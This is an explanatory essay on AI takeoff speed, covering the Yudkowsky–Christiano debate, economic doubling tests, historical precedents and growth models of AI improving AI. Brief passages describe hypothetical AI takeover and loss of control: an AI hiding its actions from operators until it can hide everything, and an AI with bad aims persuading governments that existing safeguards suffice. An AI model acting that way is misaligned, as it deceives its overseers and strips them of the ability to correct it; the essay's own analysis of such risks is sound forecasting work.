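# AI takeoff speed, and how a slow takeoff could be steered toward resilience and cooperation

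## What takeoff speed means

Takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence that roughly matches human ability to AI that far exceeds it, and takeoff speed is how quickly that transition happens. The starting point is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, and the end point is called superintelligence. Forecasters disagree about whether the transition will take days, years or decades, partly because they expect AI to develop differently and partly because they use the same words for different measurements.

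Takeoff speed is separate from AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AGI will arrive. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophe have come to expect AGI within a few years, but think it will take a very long time to change the physical world. She thinks their disagreement with people who worry more is mostly about takeoff speed.

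### Good's argument

The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell us how to keep it under control (quoted in Vinge, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*). Some accounts omit this condition. *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* (History of Information) ends the quotation just before it.

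Most of Good's argument follows from his definition, since a machine that beats everyone at every intellectual task also beats everyone at designing machines. But to conclude that there would be an explosion, we also need a premise about how long each round of improvement takes. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, any number of rounds fits into two years. If each round instead takes twice as long as the one before, because the easy improvements are made first, ten rounds take 1,023 years. Good's argument doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

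Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next system. The generation time is how long one round of the loop takes. An intelligence explosion happens when each round speeds up the next, so that progress accelerates sharply. A software intelligence explosion is one that better algorithms drive alone, with no additional chips. Some authors define recursive self-improvement more strictly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and RAND staff checked, reserves the term for systems that can automate all or nearly all of AI research and development.

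The share of the work that AI does matters because it affects how much each improvement speeds up the next. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), illustrates this with Google's search engine. If Google made the engine 10% faster, its own staff would get faster too, because they use it. But if they spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, they would save only 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement would arrive about 1.0005 times as fast, which is a negligible feedback loop. If Google's products did nearly everything its staff needed, a 10% improvement in all of them would make the staff close to 10% more productive, and the loop would start to matter. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which a system's own work becomes the main source of its further improvement.

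### Three ways to measure speed

Bostrom measured takeoff speed by the clock time between human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (AI Impacts, 2020) lists his three ranges: minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one.

Measuring takeoff speed as a length of time requires choosing when takeoff starts and ends. Cotra calls both AGI and superintelligence "very slippery" terms, and Bostrom's own account offers several possible end points, including the level at which a single system equals all of human civilization and a later one he calls strong superintelligence. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) shows that the choice affects the estimate. It gives about a 50% chance that AI will go from being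 able to do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to 100% in under three years, but only about a 30% chance when the same percentages are applied to AI research tasks. Both estimates come from the same view of the future. They differ because Davidson expected AI research to be automated earlier than the rest of the economy, so by the time AI can do 20% of tasks in the economy, it can already do more than 20% of AI research tasks.

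Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an economic test for takeoff speed in 2018. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling, and so on.) If the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling, the takeoff is fast.

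Doubling time makes the speed of a "slow" takeoff explicit. If output grows by a fraction *g* each year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth per year | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years |
| 9% | 8 years |
| 19% | 4 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years |
| 41% | 2 years |
| 100% | 1 year |
| 3,000% | 74 days |

The top row is roughly the growth the world is used to. The world economy has never grown at anything close to 19% a year, let alone for four years in a row, so Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be faster than any growth so far. "Slow" here does not mean decades of orderly adjustment. In the text that he and Yudkowsky later argued over, Christiano contrasts slow takeoff with growth that goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30% on the way.

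His test compares one doubling with an earlier one, so it measures abruptness at least as much as speed. AI Impacts applied the test's general form to history, looking for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having previously doubled in four times as many. It found two, both before 3000 BC. One of these doublings took a thousand years, so nobody alive at the time would have noticed it, but it was still too abrupt to count as slow under the general form of the test.

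Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a fast takeoff, raises the more basic objection that a takeoff may never show up in economic output. He told Christiano in 2021 that he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI abruptly killed everyone, with no year of 3,000% growth. If he is right, economic statistics would look ordinary throughout the period when a warning would be most useful.

Cotra measures takeoff speed by progress in physical technology. Her baseline is the average pace at which scientists and engineers have improved it over the last twenty years or so, in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. She then supposes that in 2028 AI can do all their intellectual work, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields would make in each calendar year.

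An answer of one means that nothing has changed. Cotra thinks most sceptics of AI catastrophe would give an answer not far above that. They expect AI to speed research up modestly or keep it from stagnating, with no takeoff at all. On the fast view, physical technology hardly advances for some months while AI improves itself in software, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive within months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback loop also has to run through factories, robots and chip plants, so takeoff is more gradual and visible physical changes come before the fully automated scientist. Even Cotra's slow takeoff gets from automated science to an unrecognizable world in a matter of years.

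Her count avoids arguments about what qualifies as superintelligence, and it covers things that matter directly, including weapons. But someone has to judge what a "year of progress" means in fields as different as batteries and spacecraft, and that gets harder as the inventions get stranger.

### A takeoff that is both slow and fast

The measures can give different results for the same events. Suppose that in year 0 a laboratory builds AI that matches human ability, but running it costs more than hiring people, and most countries bar it from most jobs. The AI improves steadily and becomes superintelligent in year 25. By Bostrom's measure, this is a slow takeoff.

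In this scenario, the rest of the world economy stays at $100 trillion a year. Around year 20, costs fall and the bans lapse, and AI output quadruples every year from then on.

| Year | AI output ($ trillion) | World output ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 100.2 |
| 21 | 0.8 | 100.8 |
| 22 | 3.2 | 103.2 |
| 23 | 12.8 | 112.8 |
| 24 | 51.2 | 151.2 |
| 25 | 204.8 | 304.8 |

World output doubles between year 24 and year 25. It rose by only about half over the previous four years, so no four-year doubling came first, and the takeoff is fast by Christiano's test. (If the rest of the economy grows at 3% a year, the four-year rise is about 70%, and the takeoff is still fast.) The blog post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues more generally that AI can develop gradually and still have no major effect on GDP until it is close to transforming the economy.

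This result depends on the assumption that AI output quadruples each year. A reply to that post, apparently from Christiano, works out where the boundary between fast and slow lies if AI output simply adds to human output. If AI output triples each year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces as much as people do, because the total then grows from two units to four. Four years earlier AI produced 1/81 as much, so the total had grown from about one unit to two, and slightly more than doubled once growth in human output is included. Threefold growth is therefore about the dividing line. If people and AI make each other more productive, the economic effects begin earlier and the takeoff is slower. The commenter raises their probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, with nearly all of that close to the boundary, and expects some plausible ways of valuing output to give "fast"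 and others "slow". Because the result can depend on how AI research is valued, the test works better as a rough guide than as a strict cutoff.

### Four questions that people run together

"Slow" and "fast" takeoff often cover four separate questions: how quickly AI improves, how smoothly it improves, how many actors stay near the frontier, and whether the change stays inside laboratories or reaches the wider economy.

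A takeoff is smooth if progress has no sudden jumps. AI Impacts, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, measures a jump by how many years of progress at the past rate would have produced the same improvement, which applies Cotra's unit to a single advance. Progress without jumps can still be very fast. The essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. According to the essay, Davidson estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them.

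In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, the blogger Raemon proposes saying "smooth" and "sharp" instead of "slow" and "fast". Raemon worries that policymakers will hear "slow" and assume they have longer to wait. A smooth takeoff might well arrive sooner than a sharp one, since moderately good AI would already be helping to build better AI. Yudkowsky disputes that. In the graph he considers correct, the line for slow takeoff begins to rise shortly before the line for fast takeoff peaks, and it peaks later.

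Takeoff speed can affect how many actors lead. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it has a lead large enough for it to impose its will on all others. In a multipolar world, several actors stay comparably powerful. Cotra's count illustrates how a faster takeoff could widen a lead. Suppose a country is six months ahead of its rivals in AI, and that this lead carries over fully into weapons. Its weapons would be half a year ahead at the old pace of technology, five years ahead at ten years of progress per calendar year, and 200 years ahead at 400. But speed alone doesn't determine the outcome, because a fast takeoff could remain multipolar if rivals stole or copied each new system within days, and a gradual one could still end with a single winner if one actor controlled the supply of chips.

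The last distinction is between what AI can do in the laboratory and its effects elsewhere. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. One forecaster may predict AGI by 2030 and another no major effect on employment until 2045, and both can be right. Yudkowsky gives the example of vaccines. By 2021, designing one took about a day and most of the remaining time went to bureaucracy, so designing it faster would have saved very little time. Similarly, a software intelligence explosion could run its course while shops, hospitals and building sites look much as they did the year before.

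### Why speed matters for steering

Speed determines how much warning people get. Governments and companies have something to react to if weaker AI changes industry and politics before much stronger AI appears, but most of them do not if the change stays inside a laboratory until late. Speed also limits how many mistakes they can correct. If it takes six months to notice a failure, agree on a remedy and put it in place, a ten-year takeoff has room for about twenty corrections, a two-year takeoff for four, and a takeoff of a few weeks for none. The research group Forethought, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expects an intelligence explosion to be too quick for the extended deliberation and slow trial and error that human institutions normally use to handle new problems. A head start of the same length also gives a bigger advantage when technology moves faster, so speed affects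 whether several parties can still bargain with one another or one party no longer needs to. Cotra argues for slowing AI down to gain time to adjust, and would gladly take a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before having to deal with that of 2200.

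## Arguments and historical precedents

People argued about takeoff speed long before there was much to measure. They reasoned from evolution, nuclear physics and the history of invention, and many forecasters still start from the same comparisons.

### One system or a whole economy

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that one AI, possibly in somebody's basement, could improve its own design, use the better design to find further improvements, and leave everyone else behind before the world had time to react. This would require intelligence to depend mostly on a few general methods, which a system with access to its own code could keep refining without much outside help. Hanson thought ability consisted of many separate tools and pieces of knowledge. Many people and firms each invent a few of these and trade for or copy others,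 so a system working alone would miss nearly everything the others discover. He therefore expected the whole economy to speed up together, with no single project getting far ahead.

Yudkowsky later said that AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2 and GPT-3 had refuted Hanson's expectations. AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 are DeepMind programs that play Go and predict the shapes of proteins, and GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. These systems are decent evidence that general learning methods can beat a lot of specialised work. They are much weaker evidence that a small, isolated project could build an AI that takes off by improving itself, since none of them improved itself and GPT-3 needed text, chips and money from the wider economy.

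Christiano took over the gradual side of the argument in 2018 with his essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He is a gradualist only relative to others in the debate. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, and a comment on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reports that he now thinks a slow one is only 40% likely.

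### Christiano's argument

The core of the 2018 essay has three premises:

1. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse one would affect growth and military power almost as much.
3. People invest heavily in whatever pays, so they will build and use the slightly worse one as soon as they can.

If all three hold, the world is already changing very quickly by the time the extremely capable system arrives. Christiano also puts the argument in terms of money. If someone can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much to train one that could merely transform it, and collecting enormous profits for six months. A rival could also have spent less, earlier, on a smaller military advantage.

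He answers most arguments for a sudden jump by applying the first premise again. AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Today's AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI will be quick to deploy, so the systems in between should take an intermediate amount of time to deploy.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky accepted the essay's first premise but thought it established almost nothing. He noted that an hour before the first nuclear pile sustained a chain reaction, there was a pile that almost could, and that the Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but those prototypes didn't fly 80% slower.

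He mainly disputed the second premise, arguing that 95% of the technology often produces far less than 10% of the effect. For example, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions. An AI's situation can also cause a sudden jump in its effects. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing from its operators has a reason to behave well and wait until it can hide everything. It might gain that ability within hours, and would then have a reason to act.

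He disputed the third premise, arguing that investors have to know which path to invest in. Even if a trillion dollars were going into AI, the route that matters could be a sideline on which someone spends $1 billion before anyone else has spent $100 million. He thinks a lot of technology has come from poorly funded areas like that.

Christiano agreed that neglected areas can progress suddenly, but expected people to notice anything as valuable as AGI and invest heavily in it beforehand. He said his view would move toward Yudkowsky's if spending on AI research went from a total of $100 billion over all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

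Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. The first is nearly true by definition, and the third adds little to the argument without the second, because nobody has a reason to invest heavily in a slightly worse AI that can't do anything valuable.

### Chimpanzees, elephants and dinosaurs

Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is our own species. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of our "brain tech" but nowhere near 10% of our effect on the world. Natural selection adds genes slowly, so few can separate the two species. Yet brains selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans could also build nuclear plants. He concludes that for some possible minds, a small change in design brings a wide range of abilities at once.

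Christiano replied that evolution wasn't optimizing chimpanzees for usefulness. A process can smoothly improve the traits it optimizes for while others, such as technological skill in evolution's case, change abruptly. AI developers do optimize for usefulness, so if general reasoning helps, he argued, they will build it in early, while the overall system is still weak. Yudkowsky found that quite plausible but didn't think a slow takeoff followed, because the developers could then give the weak general system a hundred times more compute.

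They went further into the biology in a second conversation, which Cotra joined. If humans pulled ahead mainly by growing a bigger brain of the same kind, the human case looks like steady scaling, and Yudkowsky agreed that intelligence would be less frightening in such a world. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether that is what happened:

- Christiano thinks size was the main difference between chimpanzees and humans.
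- Yudkowsky pointed out that elephant brains weigh three or four times as much as ours. If size were enough, large dinosaurs should have got there first, since a bigger brain would have cost them relatively less energy.
- Cotra answered that elephants have fewer synapses, the connections between brain cells.
- Christiano added that brains have grown fastest in lineages that were already clever, namely primates and birds. This suggests that whatever was special had appeared well before chimpanzees and humans split.

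Both accept that early humans had better "algorithms" in their heads than dinosaurs did. When Cotra asked whether there had also been a major algorithmic change between chimpanzees and humans, Yudkowsky said his model didn't require one in the same way. That weakens the chimpanzee example as evidence for a sudden gain from one new idea. But it doesn't resolve the problem with Christiano's second premise, because even if human brains are just larger versions of chimpanzee brains, their effects were far out of proportion to the change.

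Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether anyone could have foreseen humanity's rise. Christiano says that by tens of thousands of years ago, human culture was visibly accelerating on any historical timescale. Yudkowsky thinks an observer reasoning like Christiano would have looked at the handaxes and judged them less impressive than a wasp's sting.

### Chain reactions and the crossover

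Yudkowsky compares AI self-improvement to a nuclear pile, in which each neutron releases some average number of new ones, called the multiplication factor. If a pile starts with 1,000 neutrons, after 10,000 generations it will have practically none with a factor of 0.999 and about 22 million with a factor of 1.001. A 0.2% change in the factor separates a reaction that dies out from one that runs away. By analogy, AI that is mediocre at self-improvement might come only days before AI that is great at it.

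The comparison leaves out how long each generation lasts. At a factor of 1.001, the number of neutrons takes 693 generations to double, which is quick in a pile because a generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second. If one round of AI improvement took a month, 693 rounds would take 58 years. Crossing the threshold therefore produces a fast takeoff only if the rounds are very short or the factor soon climbs well above one.

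Christiano's alternative is a crossover between two sources of progress. In a simple version, human researchers improve AI at a constant rate *h*, and AI of quality *A* improves itself at a rate *rA*, so that

d*A*/d*t* = *h* + *rA*.

AI's contribution catches up with the human one when *rA* = *h*. Progress is then running at 2*h*, twice the old speed, and it accelerates from there without a jump. Christiano therefore expects AI to overtake human researchers when it needs about as long as they do to double AI's ability, roughly a year by his estimate, rather than only when it can do so in ten seconds.

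He gave an example in which AI's output doubles in a year while people do the work, then in six months once AI takes over, then in three, and so on. If the pattern continued, ten doublings after the handover would fit inside twelve months and multiply output about a thousandfold. The final stage is very short even in this gradualist's example, and his takeoff is slow because of how much he expects to happen before that stage.

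Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing when they discussed the time to "foom", meaning how long a given AI would need to reach superintelligence by itself. Both think that a system able to do it in two years will exist before one able to do it in two hours. They disagree about whether the gap between them will be longer than two years. If it is, the slower system will reach superintelligence before the faster one exists. Christiano guessed that the time needed halves each year. Getting from two years to two hours takes about thirteen halvings, so the slower system would have a head start of about thirteen years. Yudkowsky doubts that there is a smooth curve to extrapolate. He thought GPT-3 wouldn't reach superintelligence even with a billion times as long to think, but that a system just past the threshold might do so quickly.

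Christiano thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely in one case, which is if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or are unable to, for reasons unrelated to what the AI can do, and then one day start. The crossover would then come late and all at once. Anyone who wants to hold back automated research has to account for this possibility.

### Bombs, aeroplanes and Go

Christiano said that AI would develop like early computers, cars, solar panels or "basically anything else", and that Yudkowsky was predicting it would develop like nuclear weapons. They came to describe their disagreement as "industry" against "innovation". In Christiano's account, inventions start out crude and cheap, and become predictable as they grow important enough to attract money. The Wright Flyer flew, but aeroplanes had to get much better before they mattered, and by then there was an industry improving them.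 He also said that people had looked at all the examples they could find and found almost nothing as abrupt as what Yudkowsky expects.

He accepted that the atomic bomb is further toward Yudkowsky's end than almost anything else, but noted that the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country responsible for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. He thought a significant improvement in destruction per dollar would have taken a few more years and tens of billions more. Yudkowsky replied that even nuclear weapons can look like business as usual on the right graph. Destruction per dollar, averaged over the whole programme, didn't jump the way destruction per bomb did.

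Go is a more useful precedent because its progress can be measured. Go programs had been improving by about 200 Elo points (a measure of playing strength) a year. DeepMind's strongest system was rated about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken sixteen years, but it took about five, which put the system about eleven years ahead of schedule. Some of the lead came from extra hardware, and systems that train against themselves tend to get inflated ratings. Christiano first estimated the lead at five or six years, then revised it to about ten.

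That is a big jump, and he thinks his theory explains it: very few people had worked on Go, and then a large laboratory did. The explanation seems right, but it only suggests gradual progress to AGI if the approach that turns out to work is already attracting heavy investment. Rob Bensinger, who took part in a later session between Yudkowsky and Christiano, questioned using the usual record of innovations here at all. An undiscovered algorithm might do science as well as people do without needing enormous compute. Whether it exists is a fact about the physical world, and the low impact of most past inventions doesn't rule it out.

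The two also disagreed about how much of this would reach the economy. Yudkowsky thinks rich countries turn down most improvements. They restrict house building, and a car that can drive itself in 99% of situations has almost no commercial value there. Cotra answered that chip design, manufacturing and logistics are much less regulated and mostly out of customers' sight. Yudkowsky granted that if chipmakers used AI's help at every stage of production, this would be a bigger part of a takeoff than he usually pictures. But it might hardly show in GDP. If compute production is 2.5% of world output and quadruples, total output rises by only 7.5%.

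### Why they could hardly find a bet

Christiano offered to bet Yudkowsky on almost anything, including benchmarks, wages and the size of industries. The offer led to very little, and the retrospective *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism* describes the participants as tending to speak past each other. This was partly because both men forecast the next few years by extending trends, so their numbers were similar. Yudkowsky's distinctive predictions are about the final stage of AI development, when he expects to be dead and so could not collect on a bet. A year of 10% world economic growth before then would have counted in Christiano's favor, but no equally clear event would have counted in Yudkowsky's.

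Yudkowsky expected some trends to break upward, but said that in 2015 he couldn't have singled out Go and would have needed to bet on a basket of trends. Christiano complained that someone who keeps saying his opponents will be surprised should be able to say something in advance about where. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky is wrong about how takeoff ends.

Yudkowsky and Christiano did name some looser markers of whose view was right. Yudkowsky said that spending above $50 billion on a single AGI project would be slight evidence for Christiano's view, and that $10 trillion would favour it by perhaps twenty to one. Christiano said he would count slow growth of the AI industry as evidence for Yudkowsky's view, along with any big break in the relationship between a model's size and its performance. Investment has since grown much as Christiano expected, though he was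 wrong to think that Nvidia would lose ground to other AI companies. In November 2021 the two discussed the subject again because of EfficientZero, a system reported to learn Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky thought that, if true, this flatly contradicted Christiano's view as applied to modern AI.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did record one bet, on whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Yudkowsky won in 2025, when Google and OpenAI both announced systems that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Someone who had thought the two equally good forecasters should now favour him by about two to one, a modest update for a result that both men had considered unlikely. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from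 the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals were weak evidence about AI's progress, because the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. That is a reason not to treat that summer's results as a sudden leap, but it doesn't change how surprising they would have looked in 2021.

### World output since 10,000 BC

When AI Impacts applied Christiano's economic test to the past, it took its estimates of world output from Wikipedia, which drew most of them from a series the economist J. Bradford DeLong published in 1998. It found two exceptions. The later one was a doubling in 1,000 years, from 4000 to 3000 BC. The earlier one took 6,000 years, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, so to pass the test, output would have had to double previously in four times as long, or 24,000 years. The record is too thin to check this directly, so AI Impacts used the growth rate just beforehand, $0.6 billion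 in 15,000 years, to estimate that a doubling would have taken around 45,000 years.

These estimates are very rough reconstructions, spaced thousands of years apart. If most of a doubling happened in a 300-year burst, the data wouldn't show it, and the calculated doubling time depends heavily on which dates have estimates. A slump can also distort the test. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but not in the 1,200 years just before, partly because it fell between 1100 and 1300. This would be a third exception if there had not been an earlier doubling.

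The Industrial Revolution counts as slow by Christiano's measure. The oldest exception, which looks abrupt, coincides roughly with the start of farming, a period with hardly any data. These two great accelerations in economic history therefore give only weak support for expecting a slow takeoff, not enough to justify a confident numerical estimate.

### Losing control before output grows

GDP growth may also be the wrong thing to measure. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that what matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He argues that this could easily come before growth in world output accelerates to 9% or more a year.

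He reasons that the two events need different abilities and have different delays. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and firms have to design products, test them and build factories. An AI that runs a political faction from behind the scenes could cost a million dollars a day and still be worth it. An AI with bad aims might not even need to seize power. If only a small group is calling for more safeguards, the AI could win by helping to persuade governments that the existing ones work. Superpowers could also hoard their best AI, which would then change the balance of power without being for sale.

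Kokotajlo cites European conquest as a precedent for power shifting before economic growth accelerates. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output didn't pick up much until around 1850. Christiano has compared a slow takeoff to an Industrial Revolution that happens 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, the 150-year gap would shrink to between 18 months and 15 years, during which power would already have shifted but output would still look normal. Kokotajlo warns against relying on the analogy, and it is hard to say what in it corresponds to an AI with the wrong goals.

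In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett adds that new general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine and the computer can reduce output at first while firms pay to reorganise around them. This is another reason GDP might lag.

Christiano wasn't persuaded and, by Kokotajlo's account, replied that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies will be able to deploy each generation, and speed up the economy with it, in the months or years before a substantially better one exists. This argument works for software that people can adopt immediately, but less well for anything that needs a factory or a licence. It also depends on new generations not arriving too quickly, and recursive self-improvement would shorten the time between them.

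Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by conditions before the point of no return: whether there are smaller failures to learn from, AI systems are varied, people are alarmed, several projects are close to the lead, and the world is already changing in strange ways. These conditions are harder to measure than GDP, but they are much closer to what people would need in order to respond.

### When the product does the research

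People did the research in all these industrial cases, and technologies such as aeroplanes and the atomic bomb didn't design their own successors. Historical progress must have been smooth partly because the number of capable researchers grows slowly, but a laboratory whose researchers are AI systems can add more of them by adding chips.

Precedent is therefore a better guide to the period before AI takes over most AI research than to the period after it. It gives good reason to expect crude early versions, heavy spending once the value is obvious, and fewer surprises where many people are working. The later period has a few partial precedents. Computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades without an explosion, but people still did most of the thinking, so the feedback loop was weak for the same reason as with Google's search engine.

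The closest precedent is human culture overtaking genetic evolution, because culture was a product of evolution and then became the main source of improvement. Christiano thinks, in line with his crossover argument, that this happened when culture was about as fast as evolution. Yudkowsky asked when in hominid history that was, and nobody could give a date. Even a good date wouldn't tell us how much harder each improvement in AI is to find than the last, because it would be evidence about brains and culture.

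## Mathematical models of AI improving AI

Economists have a standard way of measuring how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Researchers can apply it to AI to express some of the arguments about takeoff as calculations, though several of the numbers are still guesses.

### The growth equations

Most of the models adapt one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out how. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research AI can do on a fixed stock of chips, and let *L* be the amount of research labour. Then *A* grows at the rate

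d*A*/d*t* = δ · *L*^λ · *A*^(1−β),

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ captures duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6), because some of them repeat each other's work. The exponent β captures ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, then each time *A* doubles, the percentage by which the same researchers can improve it in a month falls by about 29%.

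While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, *L* depends on how many AI researchers the chips can run, so *L* = *C* · *A*, where *C* is the stock of compute. Hold *C* fixed, and doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the workforce. Putting *C* · *A* in place of *L* gives

d*A*/d*t* = *k* · *A*^*p*, with *p* = 1 + λ − β,

where *k* collects the constants. If *p* is exactly 1, *A* grows exponentially. If *p* is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls over time. If *p* is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising and the curve becomes vertical at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects infinitely capable AI. The date tells them when, at the latest, something the model leaves out must take over.

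Since *p* = 1 + λ − β, it exceeds 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, that is, when λ/β exceeds 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson call this ratio *r*, the returns to software research, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their *r* is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Ord uses *r* for the exponent *p* instead, so with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, *r* is 1.1 in his notation and 1.2 in theirs.

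Eth and Davidson explain the threshold with imaginary AI researchers who each write one paper a month. At first there is one researcher, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, two researchers need three months for the six, four researchers need four and a half months for the eighteen, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed then keeps rising by half each time, all the doublings fit into eight months. Each doubling takes more papers than the last in both cases, but in the second the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed.

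Suppose the first doubling takes six months and λ is 0.6. The equation implies that each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

| β | *p* | *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Date of the vertical asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 76% | 23 months | month 25 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 93% | 45 months | month 90 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% | 60 months | none |
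| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 107% | 84 months | none |

With β = 0.5, for example, the doublings take 6 months, then 5.6, then 5.2, and the whole series adds up to 6 / (1 − 0.933), or about 90 months.

Ten doublings improve the software about a thousandfold. Even in the bottom row, where there is no explosion, that takes only seven years. Whether *r* is above or below one determines the long-run path of growth, but it is a weaker guide to the first few years, which are the ones people have to plan for. The pace also depends on how much research effort is duplicated. With *r* = 3 and no duplication (λ = 1), each doubling would take 63% as long as the last, compared with 76% in the table.

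### Estimating the returns to research

People can estimate *r* before AI takes over the research. Dividing the growth equation by *A* gives the growth rate of *A*, which is δ · *L*^λ · *A*^(−β). This rate stays constant only if λ times the growth rate of *L* equals β times the growth rate of *A*. So when the rate is constant, *r*, which is λ/β, equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

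Eth and Davidson apply this to algorithms of all kinds. The median class of algorithms improved by about 28% a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by roughly 7% a year. That gives an *r* of about 4, but they are especially cautious about this estimate because jobs and degrees are a poor measure of research on any particular algorithm.

Their best data come from image recognition, where Epoch AI estimated *r* at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing AI learns from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles called satisfiability problems. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite newer central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of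 AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed at those levels after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half.

All of these figures come from a period when researchers also had more compute every year. Eth and Davidson first raise their estimate to between 1 and 4, because efficiency figures don't count improvements in what AI can do or in how developers refine it after its main training. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where the stock of chips stops growing. That range includes values at which AI progress would speed up and values at which it would slow down.

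### Improvement comes in rounds

The growth equation assumes that every tiny gain goes straight back into research. In reality someone has to design a new model, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord therefore counts in rounds, and lets the generation time vary from one round to the next. He proves that *A* reaches a vertical asymptote if and only if two conditions hold:

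- The generation times of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

The proof has two cases. If only finitely many rounds fit in before a given date, *A* is still finite on that date, because it has received finitely many finite gains. If infinitely many rounds fit in, *A* passes every level before that date unless the gains add up to a finite total.

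Generation time therefore has to shrink to zero fast enough that all the rounds together take a finite time. Suppose round *n* takes 1/*n* years and multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. The gains are enormous, but there is no asymptote, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on has no upper limit. If round *n* instead takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to *A*, there is an asymptote, but it is about a century away. An asymptote is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for fast growth.

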